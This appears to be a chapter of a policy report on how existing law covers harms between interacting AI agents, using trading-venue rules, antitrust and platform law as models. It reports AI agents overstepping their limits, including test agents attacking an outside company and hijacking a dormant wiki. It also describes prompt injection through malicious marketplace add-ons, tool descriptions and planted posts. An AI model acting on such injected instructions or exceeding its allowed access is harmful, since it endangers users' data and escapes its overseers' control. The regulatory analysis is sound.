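At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, an American fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. According to a report that September by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

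This trading made the fund's program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would be 900. If high-frequency traders pushed the volume up to 30,000 by trading with each other, the target would rise to 2,700, even though no new buyers had arrived. The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures began to recover, but the panic had already spread to individual shares. Many firms had switched off their trading programs, so some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were over 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

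The causes are still in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues found in the futures data that high-frequency traders didn't change their behavior as prices fell, so they neither started the crash nor absorbed it. American prosecutors later blamed part of the imbalance on fake orders from a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. By the regulators' account, though, the fund's program followed its owner's instructions exactly. Testing that program alone in a calm market would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

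### What a trading firm must test

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, regulates both the firms that trade by algorithm and the venues where they trade. Trading counts as algorithmic if a program automatically decides any parameter of an order, such as timing, price or quantity. A program that only suggests an investment to a trader is outside the definition, provided the trader also executes the order without an algorithm. Trading still counts as algorithmic if a person approves each order that a program has designed, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities markets authority.

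Financial law therefore covers an agent built on a language model as soon as the agent sets the price of an order. ESMA notes that trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the Act is much less strict on such an agent than the older financial law.

Technical standard 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets out the firm's duties. Before using or substantially updating an algorithm, the firm must test that it behaves as intended, follows the venue's rules and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must do most of this testing in an environment separate from live trading. It then sets limits on how many products the algorithm may trade, on how many venues, and at what prices and volumes.

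ESMA treats any change that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risk profile or compliance as a substantial update, and suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace a data feed. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. ESMA's definition is far broader than the AI Act's marker for a modified model, which is set at a third of the original training compute. It also suits agents better, because a new tool or data source can change what an agent does without any training.

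A firm that rents its algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance, in ESMA's words. Its contract should give it access to test records and let it suspend trading without the supplier's consent. A trading firm has leverage over its supplier that the supermarket with the hiring agent lacked, because a supplier that refuses access can't easily sell to anyone who has to comply.

American law puts a similar duty on brokers. Under the SEC's market access rule of 2010, a broker that can send orders to an exchange must check every order, including those from its customers, against limits that the broker controls. Knight Capital was the first firm penalized under the rule. On 1 August 2012, new software was missing from one of the firm's eight servers, and old code on that server began sending orders by mistake. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four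 million trades and lost over $460 million.

A limit is useful only if it stops the order. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, but the rest went to a selling algorithm, and $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader canceled it. British regulators found that the trader had been able to dismiss a warning without reading all of it. After the resulting crash in Nordic markets, ESMA reviewed firms' controls across the EU. It now distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader must not be able to override, from soft blocks, which are warnings the trader can dismiss.

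### What the venue must test

Technical standard 7, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), regulates the trading venue. A venue must examine prospective members before giving them access and reassess its members every year. It must also require members to use its own facilities for conformance testing, which checks that a member's system can connect, submit and cancel orders, and recover after losing its connection.

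The rules on how algorithms interact are weaker. A venue must offer a simulator that includes disorderly conditions, or special test products that members can trade. Members must certify that they have tested their algorithms against such conditions and explain how. But they don't have to use the venue's simulator, and the venue doesn't have to check whether the tests were adequate. The standard also doesn't require anyone to run several members' algorithms together before they trade in the live market. The law relies mainly on limits and monitoring during trading to address harm from these interactions.

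| | Trading firm | Trading venue |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Withstand twice its highest message and trading volumes of the past six months | Handle twice its highest number of messages per second of the past five years |
| Limits on orders | Price, value, volume and number of messages | Price, value and volume, plus orders per second from each member |
| Monitoring | All algorithmic trading under its name, with alerts within five seconds | Orders from each member and from all members together, with alerts within five seconds |
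| Emergency stop | Cancel any or all of its own unexecuted orders | Cancel a member's orders, suspend its access or halt trading |

Only the venue, of the parties in the table, monitors everybody's orders together. In 2010 the fund could see the total volume but not that a few firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. An exchange with records of each member's orders can find such a pattern, at least on its own market.

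The closest American equivalent, Regulation SCI, dates from 2014. It requires exchanges, clearing agencies and large alternative trading systems to keep their technology secure and reliable, review it yearly, and promptly tell the SEC about serious failures. An alternative system counts as large if, in four of the previous six months, it handled at least 1% of the dollar volume in all listed American shares, or at least 5% in one share and 0.25% overall. This threshold is based on the venue's share of trading, regardless of what software its members use. But Regulation SCI mainly protects the venue's own systems, so it would not cover a cascade among traders on an exchange whose systems were working properly.

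### Price bands and trading halts

After the flash crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in a share that moved too far in five minutes. The first bad trades still went through. From 2013 the exchanges replaced these pauses with a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving price band.

The band is based on the average price over the previous five minutes. It extends 5% in each direction for most large companies' shares and 10% for most smaller companies', with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less. If the average price of a large company's share is $40, it can trade only between $38 and $42. If heavy selling pushes the best offer down to $38, and the offers at that price are not filled or withdrawn within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it nationwide for five minutes, then reopens trading with an auction.

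A separate set of circuit breakers covers the whole stock market. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the market is about to close. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

European venues have more freedom. Standard 7 requires them to be able to halt or constrain trading automatically at all times but sets no percentages, and they may keep their exact settings secret so that traders can't exploit them. ESMA has proposed a revised standard with new requirements on circuit breakers.

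The evidence that trading halts work is mixed. Futures began to recover immediately after the five-second pause in 2010, which suggests that the pause helped, but this is a single case. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the American market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading four times. A working group of exchanges and market participants concluded that these halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though nobody can observe how those days would have gone without them.

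A less encouraging case is 24 August 2015, when the limit up-limit down rule paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund while trading in the shares it held was paused, so some funds reopened and then paused again.

China had a worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later it hit them again within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system. Traders who expect a closure have a reason to sell before it, and their selling can cause the fall that triggers it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, shows in a theoretical model that prices become more volatile as they approach such a limit. China's two limits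 were two percentage points apart, so a small further fall after the first halt would close the market, which left traders little chance to calm down.

### Devices with planned changes

Medical device law regulates a product with an intended use. In the United States, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a device, whether it uses a neural network or a table of thresholds. Exceptions include some software that supports a doctor's decision and lets the doctor review the reasons for its advice. The maker usually needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling anything but the lowest-risk devices.

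Approving a fixed product is awkward for software that its maker keeps retraining. In 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve planned changes together with the device. Under FDA guidance, a change plan should describe the changes, explain how each one will be developed and tested, and assess their risks and benefits. A change that follows the plan does not need a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might allow retraining on pictures from new cameras if the new version still finds at least 92% of cancers in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. The company would have to withhold a version that found only 90%. It also could not use the plan to make the software start recommending chemotherapy, because that would be a new intended use.

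The same idea could work for an agent whose maker can say in advance what will change. It fits poorly when the change comes from outside. If another company's agent began selecting the photographs sent to the skin software, the software's accuracy could fall even though its maker had changed nothing, and a plan about retraining would not apply.

### Agreements on price

Competition law covers software that carries out a human agreement. In 2015 an online poster seller, David Topkins, pleaded guilty to agreeing with rivals to fix prices on Amazon, where they used pricing algorithms to keep to the deal. The regulated unit was the agreement, since Section 1 of the American Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty similarly prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies.

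A company that independently decides to match a rival's prices has made no agreement, and American courts have long held that such parallel pricing is not illegal in itself. This makes antitrust law hard to apply to pricing agents. If the shops' agents each learn from experience not to sell the kettle below €60 because doing so starts a price war, customers pay as much as they would under a cartel, but there may be no promise, meeting or message for a court to find. Messages between the agents would be better evidence, though courts have yet to settle when an exchange between two programs counts as an agreement between their owners.

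A platform's message to the firms that use it can help show that they coordinated. In the Eturas case, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message saying that the system would cap online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting or reporting it. Sending the message was not enough by itself to prove that an agency had read it.

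American cases about shared software have depended on similar details. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 over software that recommended rents using private data from competing landlords. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to limits on its use of such data. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that shared pricing software, because licensing the same product did not in itself restrain competition between them.

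Recent state laws partly regulate the pricing tool rather than the agreement. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm" that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, and coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's 2025 law goes further but applies only to homes. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that pools data from several owners.

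Neither law clearly applies to agents that learn separately. California's definition isn't limited to private data, so it might cover several shops that use one supplier's pricing agent to read each other's websites, but a plaintiff would still have to show conspiracy or coercion. If each shop used a different agent, there might be no common algorithm.

Enforcement also depends on people who know about an agreement. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) offers up to £250,000 for reports of illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones, according to Shadow AI Watch (2026). A reward can persuade an employee to reveal an agreement, but if the agents learned to keep prices high without an agreement, there may be no employee who knows they are doing so.

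### The British regulators' statements on personal agents

Four British regulators have applied the sectoral approach to agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its members are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, published on 30 October 2026, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers, and does not create a new legal category for them.

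In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) then reported on the regulators' work and set out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the letter's complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Existing law may apply to a product from its first day, but regulators can enforce it only once they know the product exists.

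A week later, the FCA gave more detail in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplies it. The firm should understand how autonomous the system is and be able to control its risks in real time.

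A company that calls itself a technology provider may also need authorization, depending on what its agent does. The maker of an agent that compares kettles probably needs none, but if the agent gains the ability to make payments or arrange a loan, its maker may be providing a regulated service. The FCA recognizes that products can come under regulation this way after launch, and plans to keep assessing them as they change. A third-party add-on could have the same effect, and it is less obvious who would then need authorization.

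The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers' agents. Albu lists what a bank should work out, including whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. These checks cover one side of an interaction between two agents. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* had already recognized that agents interact with each other, but making each firm responsible for its own agent doesn't make any firm responsible for the market as a whole.

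### What agent platforms could borrow from trading venues

A trading venue does have some of that responsibility, and several of its tools would work on a platform that hosts agents. The operator could limit how many messages each agent sends, watch total traffic for unusual patterns and suspend an agent quickly. Limits on contacts could also stop a harmful instruction from spreading, as the earlier calculation showed. Price collars would help where agents trade. The two Amazon bots raised the textbook's price by more than 20% each time, so a rule that blocked any increase of more than 10% would have stopped them in the first round.

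However, a collar limits how fast prices change, not the level they reach. Rising 5% a round, the $50 textbook would have passed $24 million after 269 rounds without ever hitting the 10% limit. Shops whose agents quietly kept the kettle at €60 would never hit it either.

Exchanges also know their members, whereas an open agent platform admits operators it doesn't know, and one that it bans may return under another name. Finance partly solves this problem for traders who reach an exchange through a member's connection. Under standard 6, the member must vet these clients, give each a unique code and pass their orders through its own controls. If a client passes its access on to others, the member must be able to tell their orders apart, though it need not know who they are. An agent platform could likewise require a known company to vouch for each unknown agent, but this would make the platform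 less open, and the company would need a good reason to accept the risk.

Trading venues and agent platforms also differ in what their participants exchange. A share order consists mainly of a price and a quantity, which a computer can compare with a limit in microseconds. Agents exchange plans, files and code, which can't be checked against a numerical limit such as a 5% price band. The platform operator would have to judge what messages mean, and agents can disguise their meaning.

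Finally, everyone on an exchange follows one rulebook, and limit up-limit down applies a common rule on all American stock exchanges. A common rule matters because trading can move between exchanges. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Agents that use a shared protocol can move between platforms just as easily, so a platform that paused them might only send them elsewhere. A pause can also do more damage than it does on an exchange, where an investor whose order is canceled still has the shares. An agent stopped halfway through a task may already have paid for the kettle without giving the shop a delivery address.

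## Platforms, marketplaces and protocols as regulated units

A rule modeled on stock exchanges would put duties on the operator of an agent platform, but some platforms have no operator. An open agent platform is a service or software framework on which outsiders can run their own agents or publish add-ons, which are packages of instructions or code that give an agent a new ability. People use "platform" for at least five things.

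| Type | Example | Who could bear a duty | What that party can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted runtime | Custom versions of ChatGPT on OpenAI's servers | The company that runs the servers | What each agent does on those servers | Any agent it hosts |
| Open-source framework | OpenClaw, on users' own computers | The maintainers or their foundation; companies that build products on it | The code and bug reports, but not the agents | Flaws in the next version, but not copies already in use |
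| Marketplace for add-ons | ClawHub | The operator | Files, publishers' accounts, download counts | New downloads, but not installed copies |
| Site where agents post or trade | Moltbook | The operator | Posts, private messages, accounts | Posts and accounts on the site, but not what agents do elsewhere |
| Protocol | A2A | Companies that use it | Their own side of each exchange | Their own connections |

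If a law required "the platform" to suspend a dangerous agent, Moltbook's operator could comply, but OpenClaw's maintainers could not, because they have no access to agents on other people's computers.

### OpenClaw and its marketplace

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built OpenClaw as a weekend project and released it in November 2025. It connects an AI model to a user's files, messages and apps. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a non-profit foundation now maintains the software. According to OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, he still makes the technical decisions, and OpenAI is a major donor. The foundation reports 4.5 million "new claws" a week but doesn't define the term. Nobody has a reliable total of OpenClaw agents, because they run on private machines.

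The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes an early flaw that let a malicious website steal a user's access token and take control. Researchers and hobbyists then sent in far more reports than a volunteer project could easily handle. In OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger counts 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026. The maintainers published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. They fixed faults in authentication, permissions and the sandbox meant to contain an agent.

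Steinberger also explains that OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted person per agent, and that anyone else who can give the agent instructions shares its access to tools. He makes this point to criticize *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks with the safeguards switched off. His criticism of the study is fair, but an agent that reads strangers' posts or installs their add-ons no longer takes instructions only from one trusted person.

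Add-ons have caused the most documented harm. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), OpenClaw puts an add-on's instructions into the text its model reads, so a malicious add-on can influence the agent's reasoning without containing any code. In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish add-ons on ClawHub.

The security company Koi reports in *ClawHavoc* (2026) that it checked all 2,857 add-ons then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. By February 16 it had found 824 among more than 10,700 add-ons. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a higher count of at least 1,184, which investigators traced to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts 76 because it includes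 only cases its researchers confirmed by hand. Whichever count is right, a limit on uploads from new accounts would have made the campaign slower and harder, though attackers could have opened more accounts.

ClawHub now runs three automated scanners, including the malware service VirusTotal. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested them against human judgment. Two reviewers examined 180 add-ons without seeing the scanners' results and marked those that deserved a closer look. The best scanner flagged 61% of the add-ons the reviewers marked, and the worst flagged 22%. The reviewers also marked about 24% of the add-ons that no scanner had flagged. Because they marked anything that raised a definite concern, and the sample came from a pool of only 276, this result doesn't show that a quarter of ClawHub's "clean" add-ons are malicious.

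The scanners also produce many false alarms. According to *Context Matters* (2026), ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its add-ons as suspicious, Skills.sh flagged 23% and SkillsDirectory flagged 6%. In one month, Steinberger's team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose add-ons the scanner had wrongly flagged.

A legal duty to "scan all add-ons" would therefore be easy to meet but offer little protection. A drafter could instead require a marketplace to test its scanners against a human-reviewed sample and publish the error rates. The law would also have to secure access to the evidence. While Xiong and Zhang were working, the public archive of ClawHub's add-ons went offline and the site stopped showing users' comments.

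### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site where agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of its code. The site went viral in January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The cloud security company Wiz, in *Hacking Moltbook*, traced them to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register any number of agents, and people could post while posing as agents. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, humans staged one of the most famous posts, in which an agent seemed to urge others to invent a secret language.

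The number of registered accounts also overstates activity. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook in a dataset of more than 4 million posts. A law with a size threshold would need to specify whether it counts owners, registered agents or active agents, because these figures differ on Moltbook by a factor of up to 88.

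Wiz also found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. It contained every agent's access tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included keys to OpenAI's services. Because agents treat what they read as input, an attacker could have edited a popular post to include a hidden instruction and reached thousands of agents at once. Wiz reported the problem on January 31, and Moltbook's team completed the last of four fixes less than three hours later.

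Meta bought Moltbook in March and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). Atlantico's *Quand les réseaux sociaux n’ont même plus besoin de nous* (2026) reports that the site was still running in November. Days after the purchase, new terms of service made users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today. Such terms can divide costs between Meta and its users, but they can't bind a stranger harmed by an agent or cancel Meta's statutory duties. They may also hold the wrong person responsible, because anyone who had copied a token in January could have acted as somebody else's agent.

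### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries and was not written with agents in mind. Its duties increase in steps:

- A hosting service stores information that its users supply. It must let people report illegal content and must explain its decisions to remove content.
- An online platform also makes that information available to the public. It owes further duties, such as handling complaints, unless it is a small company.
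- A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU becomes a "very large online platform" once the European Commission designates it. It must assess its systemic risks every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit.

Moltbook and ClawHub both publish material that outsiders supply, so they fit the definition of an online platform in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA applies even though they began outside the EU, provided they have a "substantial connection" to it (Wright and Machin, 2026). ClawHub's operator may be small enough to be exempt from the extra platform duties, but it would still have to act on reports of malicious add-ons. A company that rents out servers for private agents resembles a cloud provider, which is a hosting service but not an online platform. The OpenClaw framework falls outside the DSA because its maintainers don't store or transmit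 anything for its users.

The Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category with similar duties. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* describes the remaining legal doubts. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between Search and Platform*, argue that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform, partly because it stores the custom versions that users build. Verfassungsblog (2026) relays the objection that chatbots should not be treated as intermediaries because the user supplies only a prompt and the service writes the rest. That objection is much weaker for Moltbook, which stores posts written by other people's agents. It would apply again if Meta filled the site with its own agents.

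### Agents as users, and messages as actions

Under the DSA, only a person or a legal entity can be a user, so an agent's owner counts but the agent doesn't. The DSA's introductory text also allows platforms to leave bots out of their totals. If every owner had 88 agents, a site could host almost 4 billion agents before the agents' owners alone reached the threshold of 45 million users. People who only come to watch also count as users, so a site with a large human audience would reach the threshold sooner. The threshold suits a law about what people see, but it is a poor measure of how many agents can influence each other.

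Whether an agent's message is "content" or an action is harder to settle. Suppose a shop's agent posts a message telling other agents to reveal their users' home addresses. A human would read this as text, but a badly protected agent would treat it as a command. The DSA's definition of illegal content is broad enough to cover information that is illegal because of the activity it relates to. A host is generally not liable for illegal content until it knows about it, and must then remove it quickly. This rule protects people reasonably well against a scam that they read over several days, but agents may have sent thousands of addresses before anyone reports the post.

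It would be more practical to ask what the platform's own computers do. Moltbook stores posts and shows them to others. A hosted runtime that lets an agent buy a kettle also carries out the payment, and rules on stored information are a poor fit for carrying out payments. A drafter could keep the existing rules for storing and publishing messages, and write separate duties for running agents and giving them access to tools.

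American law raises the same problem. Section 230 of the Communications Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes harmful material in good faith, so ClawHub doesn't become liable for the add-ons it leaves up just because it deletes others. If a user's agent posts a defamatory claim on Moltbook, Meta would argue that the user provided it. The user might reply that nobody chose those words, but even if that were true, it wouldn't by itself make Meta their author.

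Section 230's protection is weaker when the platform helped create the message, such as by supplying the model that wrote it. It also doesn't cover federal crimes or some claims about a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a driver's speed, because their claim concerned the app's design, not anyone's message. A claim that Moltbook left its database open, or let one person register a million agents, would similarly concern the operator's own conduct. A state that wants to regulate agent platforms would therefore be safer requiring secure design and limits on contacts than making operators liable for what agents write.

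### When a framework has maintainers but no provider

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or need transparency measures, such as telling people that they are talking to AI. Whether OpenClaw is an AI system is debatable, because it has no model until the user connects one. If it is, the Commission's draft guidelines could weaken the exemption, because they treat a system offered for every purpose as intended for high-risk uses too. The maintainers could answer that the Act covers only products supplied as part of a commercial activity, and that a non-profit's free software is not supplied that way.

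The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and most of their other duties begin in December 2027. The Act exempts open-source software that its makers don't supply commercially. It places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organizations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities cannot fine them for breaking these rules.

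The OpenClaw Foundation appears to fit the definition of a steward. Before the foundation existed, OpenClaw had a founder and volunteers, and probably nobody had duties under either law. Individual contributors would be poorly suited to carrying such duties. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* quotes a maintainer as saying that many first-time contributors are not developers and just had a specific problem to solve.

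Responsibility is clearer once a company builds a product on the framework. Microsoft uses OpenClaw's technology in Scout, an agent for businesses. That makes Microsoft the provider of an AI system under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires it to check the components it uses. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a supermarket building its own hiring agent with OpenClaw could also be a provider under the AI Act.

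The AI Act does not place a deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as those who install OpenClaw at home and let it talk to strangers' agents. Ordinary liability law still applies, but the owner of an agent that spreads a harmful instruction may not know it has done so, and could rarely pay for the damage.

### Protocols without an operator

A protocol is even harder to regulate directly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, much as A2A connects them to each other. An agent that uses MCP learns what each tool does by reading its description. Chu (2026) warns in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a malicious tool server can hide instructions in these descriptions and extract private data, while looking the same to the agent as a legitimate server.

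The standards body that maintains the specification could require signed descriptions in the next version, but it could not find the malicious server or disconnect anyone from it. Giving that body a duty to prevent harm would therefore be pointless. A law could instead require companies to use protocols with certain features, such as a verifiable identity for each agent and a standard way to tell it to stop. This would work for companies that want to sell to the public, but somebody running a malicious server would ignore it.

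### Whether platforms should be the duty-holder

Platform operators can often act when nobody else can. None of the 17,000 people who owned agents on Moltbook could have closed its database, and neither could the developers of the models those agents used. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined 6,309 add-ons from 2,392 publishers on two marketplaces. A regulator could deal with the two marketplace operators far more easily than with the publishers, many of whom are anonymous. China's policy on agents also relies on platforms, though officials are mostly instructed to guide them.

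Critics worry that such duties would strengthen the largest companies. If ClawHub had to spend ten minutes reviewing each new add-on, the at least 26,000 that appeared in March 2026 would have taken more than 4,300 hours, or about 27 full-time reviewers that month. The foundation's announcement lists ten employees. Meta could easily afford such a team, but a rule that only Meta could follow would leave agents with fewer places to meet. European competition rules might not help, since Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, doubts that the EU's law on dominant digital "gatekeepers" applies to agents.

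Duties that depend on reach would reduce this problem. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of add-ons accounted for 47% of downloads, so an operator could review those first. Attackers in the February campaign inflated their download counts to look trustworthy, but under this rule the higher counts would have brought their add-ons to a reviewer sooner. Operators would still rely mainly on scanners for the remaining 53% of downloads.

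Surveillance is a harder objection to answer. A platform that must look for collusion or harmful instructions has a reason to read and keep every message, including private ones. Moltbook's open database shows the danger of storing them. The DSA also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store or send. An operator could instead count messages, limit how many others each agent contacts and look for sudden changes in traffic, none of which requires reading the messages. These measures would considerably slow the spread of an instruction, but they would probably miss a few pricing agents that agree to keep the price of a kettle at €60.

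Strict rules might also push people toward software they run themselves. OpenClaw already lets them run agents at home, and with an open-weight model they need no AI company. But agents still have to meet somewhere. An agent buying a kettle, for example, must deal with a shop and a payment company, either of which can refuse it. Rules on meeting places would therefore keep much of their effect even if every agent ran on its owner's computer. They would have less effect on agents that create their own meeting place, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they set up a message board on an internal service not meant to be a platform.

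## Which harms between agents each regulated unit misses

A law on agent platforms would therefore not have covered the July 2026 attack. Laws on models, developers and applications miss other harms. Five cases show where the gaps are:

- Test escape: one developer's agents, still in testing, attack an outside company together, as in July.
- Price match: two shops' pricing agents each comply with the law but learn to keep the kettle at €60.
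- Spreading instruction: a post on an open platform tells shopping agents to reveal their users' home addresses and repeat the message.
- Buying rush: household agents buy heaters because stocks are falling, which makes stocks fall faster, though every agent works as its maker intended.
- Small-agent swarm: thousands of people run agents on a small open-weight model at home, and together the agents overload a clinic's booking site.

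For each case, the table shows whether anyone has a duty to prevent or report the harm, who holds the records and who is likely to pay. The last column grades the gap in the law, which may be that no rule applies, that the people a rule binds can't carry it out, or that the law only compensates victims afterwards.

| Case | Model or developer rules | Application rules | Platform rules | Records | Who is likely to pay | Gap |
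|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test escape | Large US developers must assess internal use but probably need not report the attack; EU duties unclear | None, as no application was on sale | None | Developer and victim | The victim, unless it proves negligence | No clear rule on reporting |
| Price match | None on pricing | None, as pricing goods is not a high-risk use | None | Each shop has its own | Customers | No rule in most countries |
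| Spreading instruction | Developers of the most powerful models must reduce systemic risks | Makers must report data breaches and some exploited flaws | Operators must remove illegal posts once they know of them | Platform, app makers and owners each have part | Mostly the victims | A rule that nobody can fully carry out |
| Buying rush | None | None before the harm | None | Shops and app makers each have part | Buyers and shops | A rule that only compensates, and only for some losses |
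| Small-agent swarm | Very few below the thresholds | None for home users | None | The clinic has traffic logs, the owners may have the rest | The clinic and its patients | A rule that nobody can carry out |

### Agents still in testing

Whether the EU's AI Act applied to the July test depends on when a model reaches the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, held outside a laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental break-in.

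The European Commission told MLex (2026) that the Act might also apply because internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The Act's introductory text gives this view some support. It excludes a provider's own model from the model duties if the provider uses it purely internally, the use isn't essential to a product or service for others, and it doesn't affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that its test met all three conditions, but the Commission could reply that agents that open strangers' datasets affect people's rights.

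Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case does not give companies enough legal certainty. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their models and code on sites such as GitHub may come under the Act. Because of the exemption, the Act could apply to a student's small published model but not to a laboratory's most powerful unpublished one.

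*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the Code of Practice's incident duties cover a model's whole life, including the time before release. Signatories therefore have these duties for a model on its way to the market, but it is unclear whether they also have them for a model they never mean to release.

Even if the Act applies, a developer has to report only a "serious incident". The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

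Another incident shows how uncertain the threshold is. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged about 18,000 posts there over two months. Outside researchers discovered them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for several kinds of serious harm, but no obvious deadline for unintended behavior that harms nobody.

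OpenAI filed a report anyway. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki met the legal definition. The Code uses "near misses" for a developer's own risk reviews, not for reports to the authorities. OpenAI filed no formal report on the separate RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

The AI Office can also ask questions without waiting for a report, but only about incidents it has heard of. According to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

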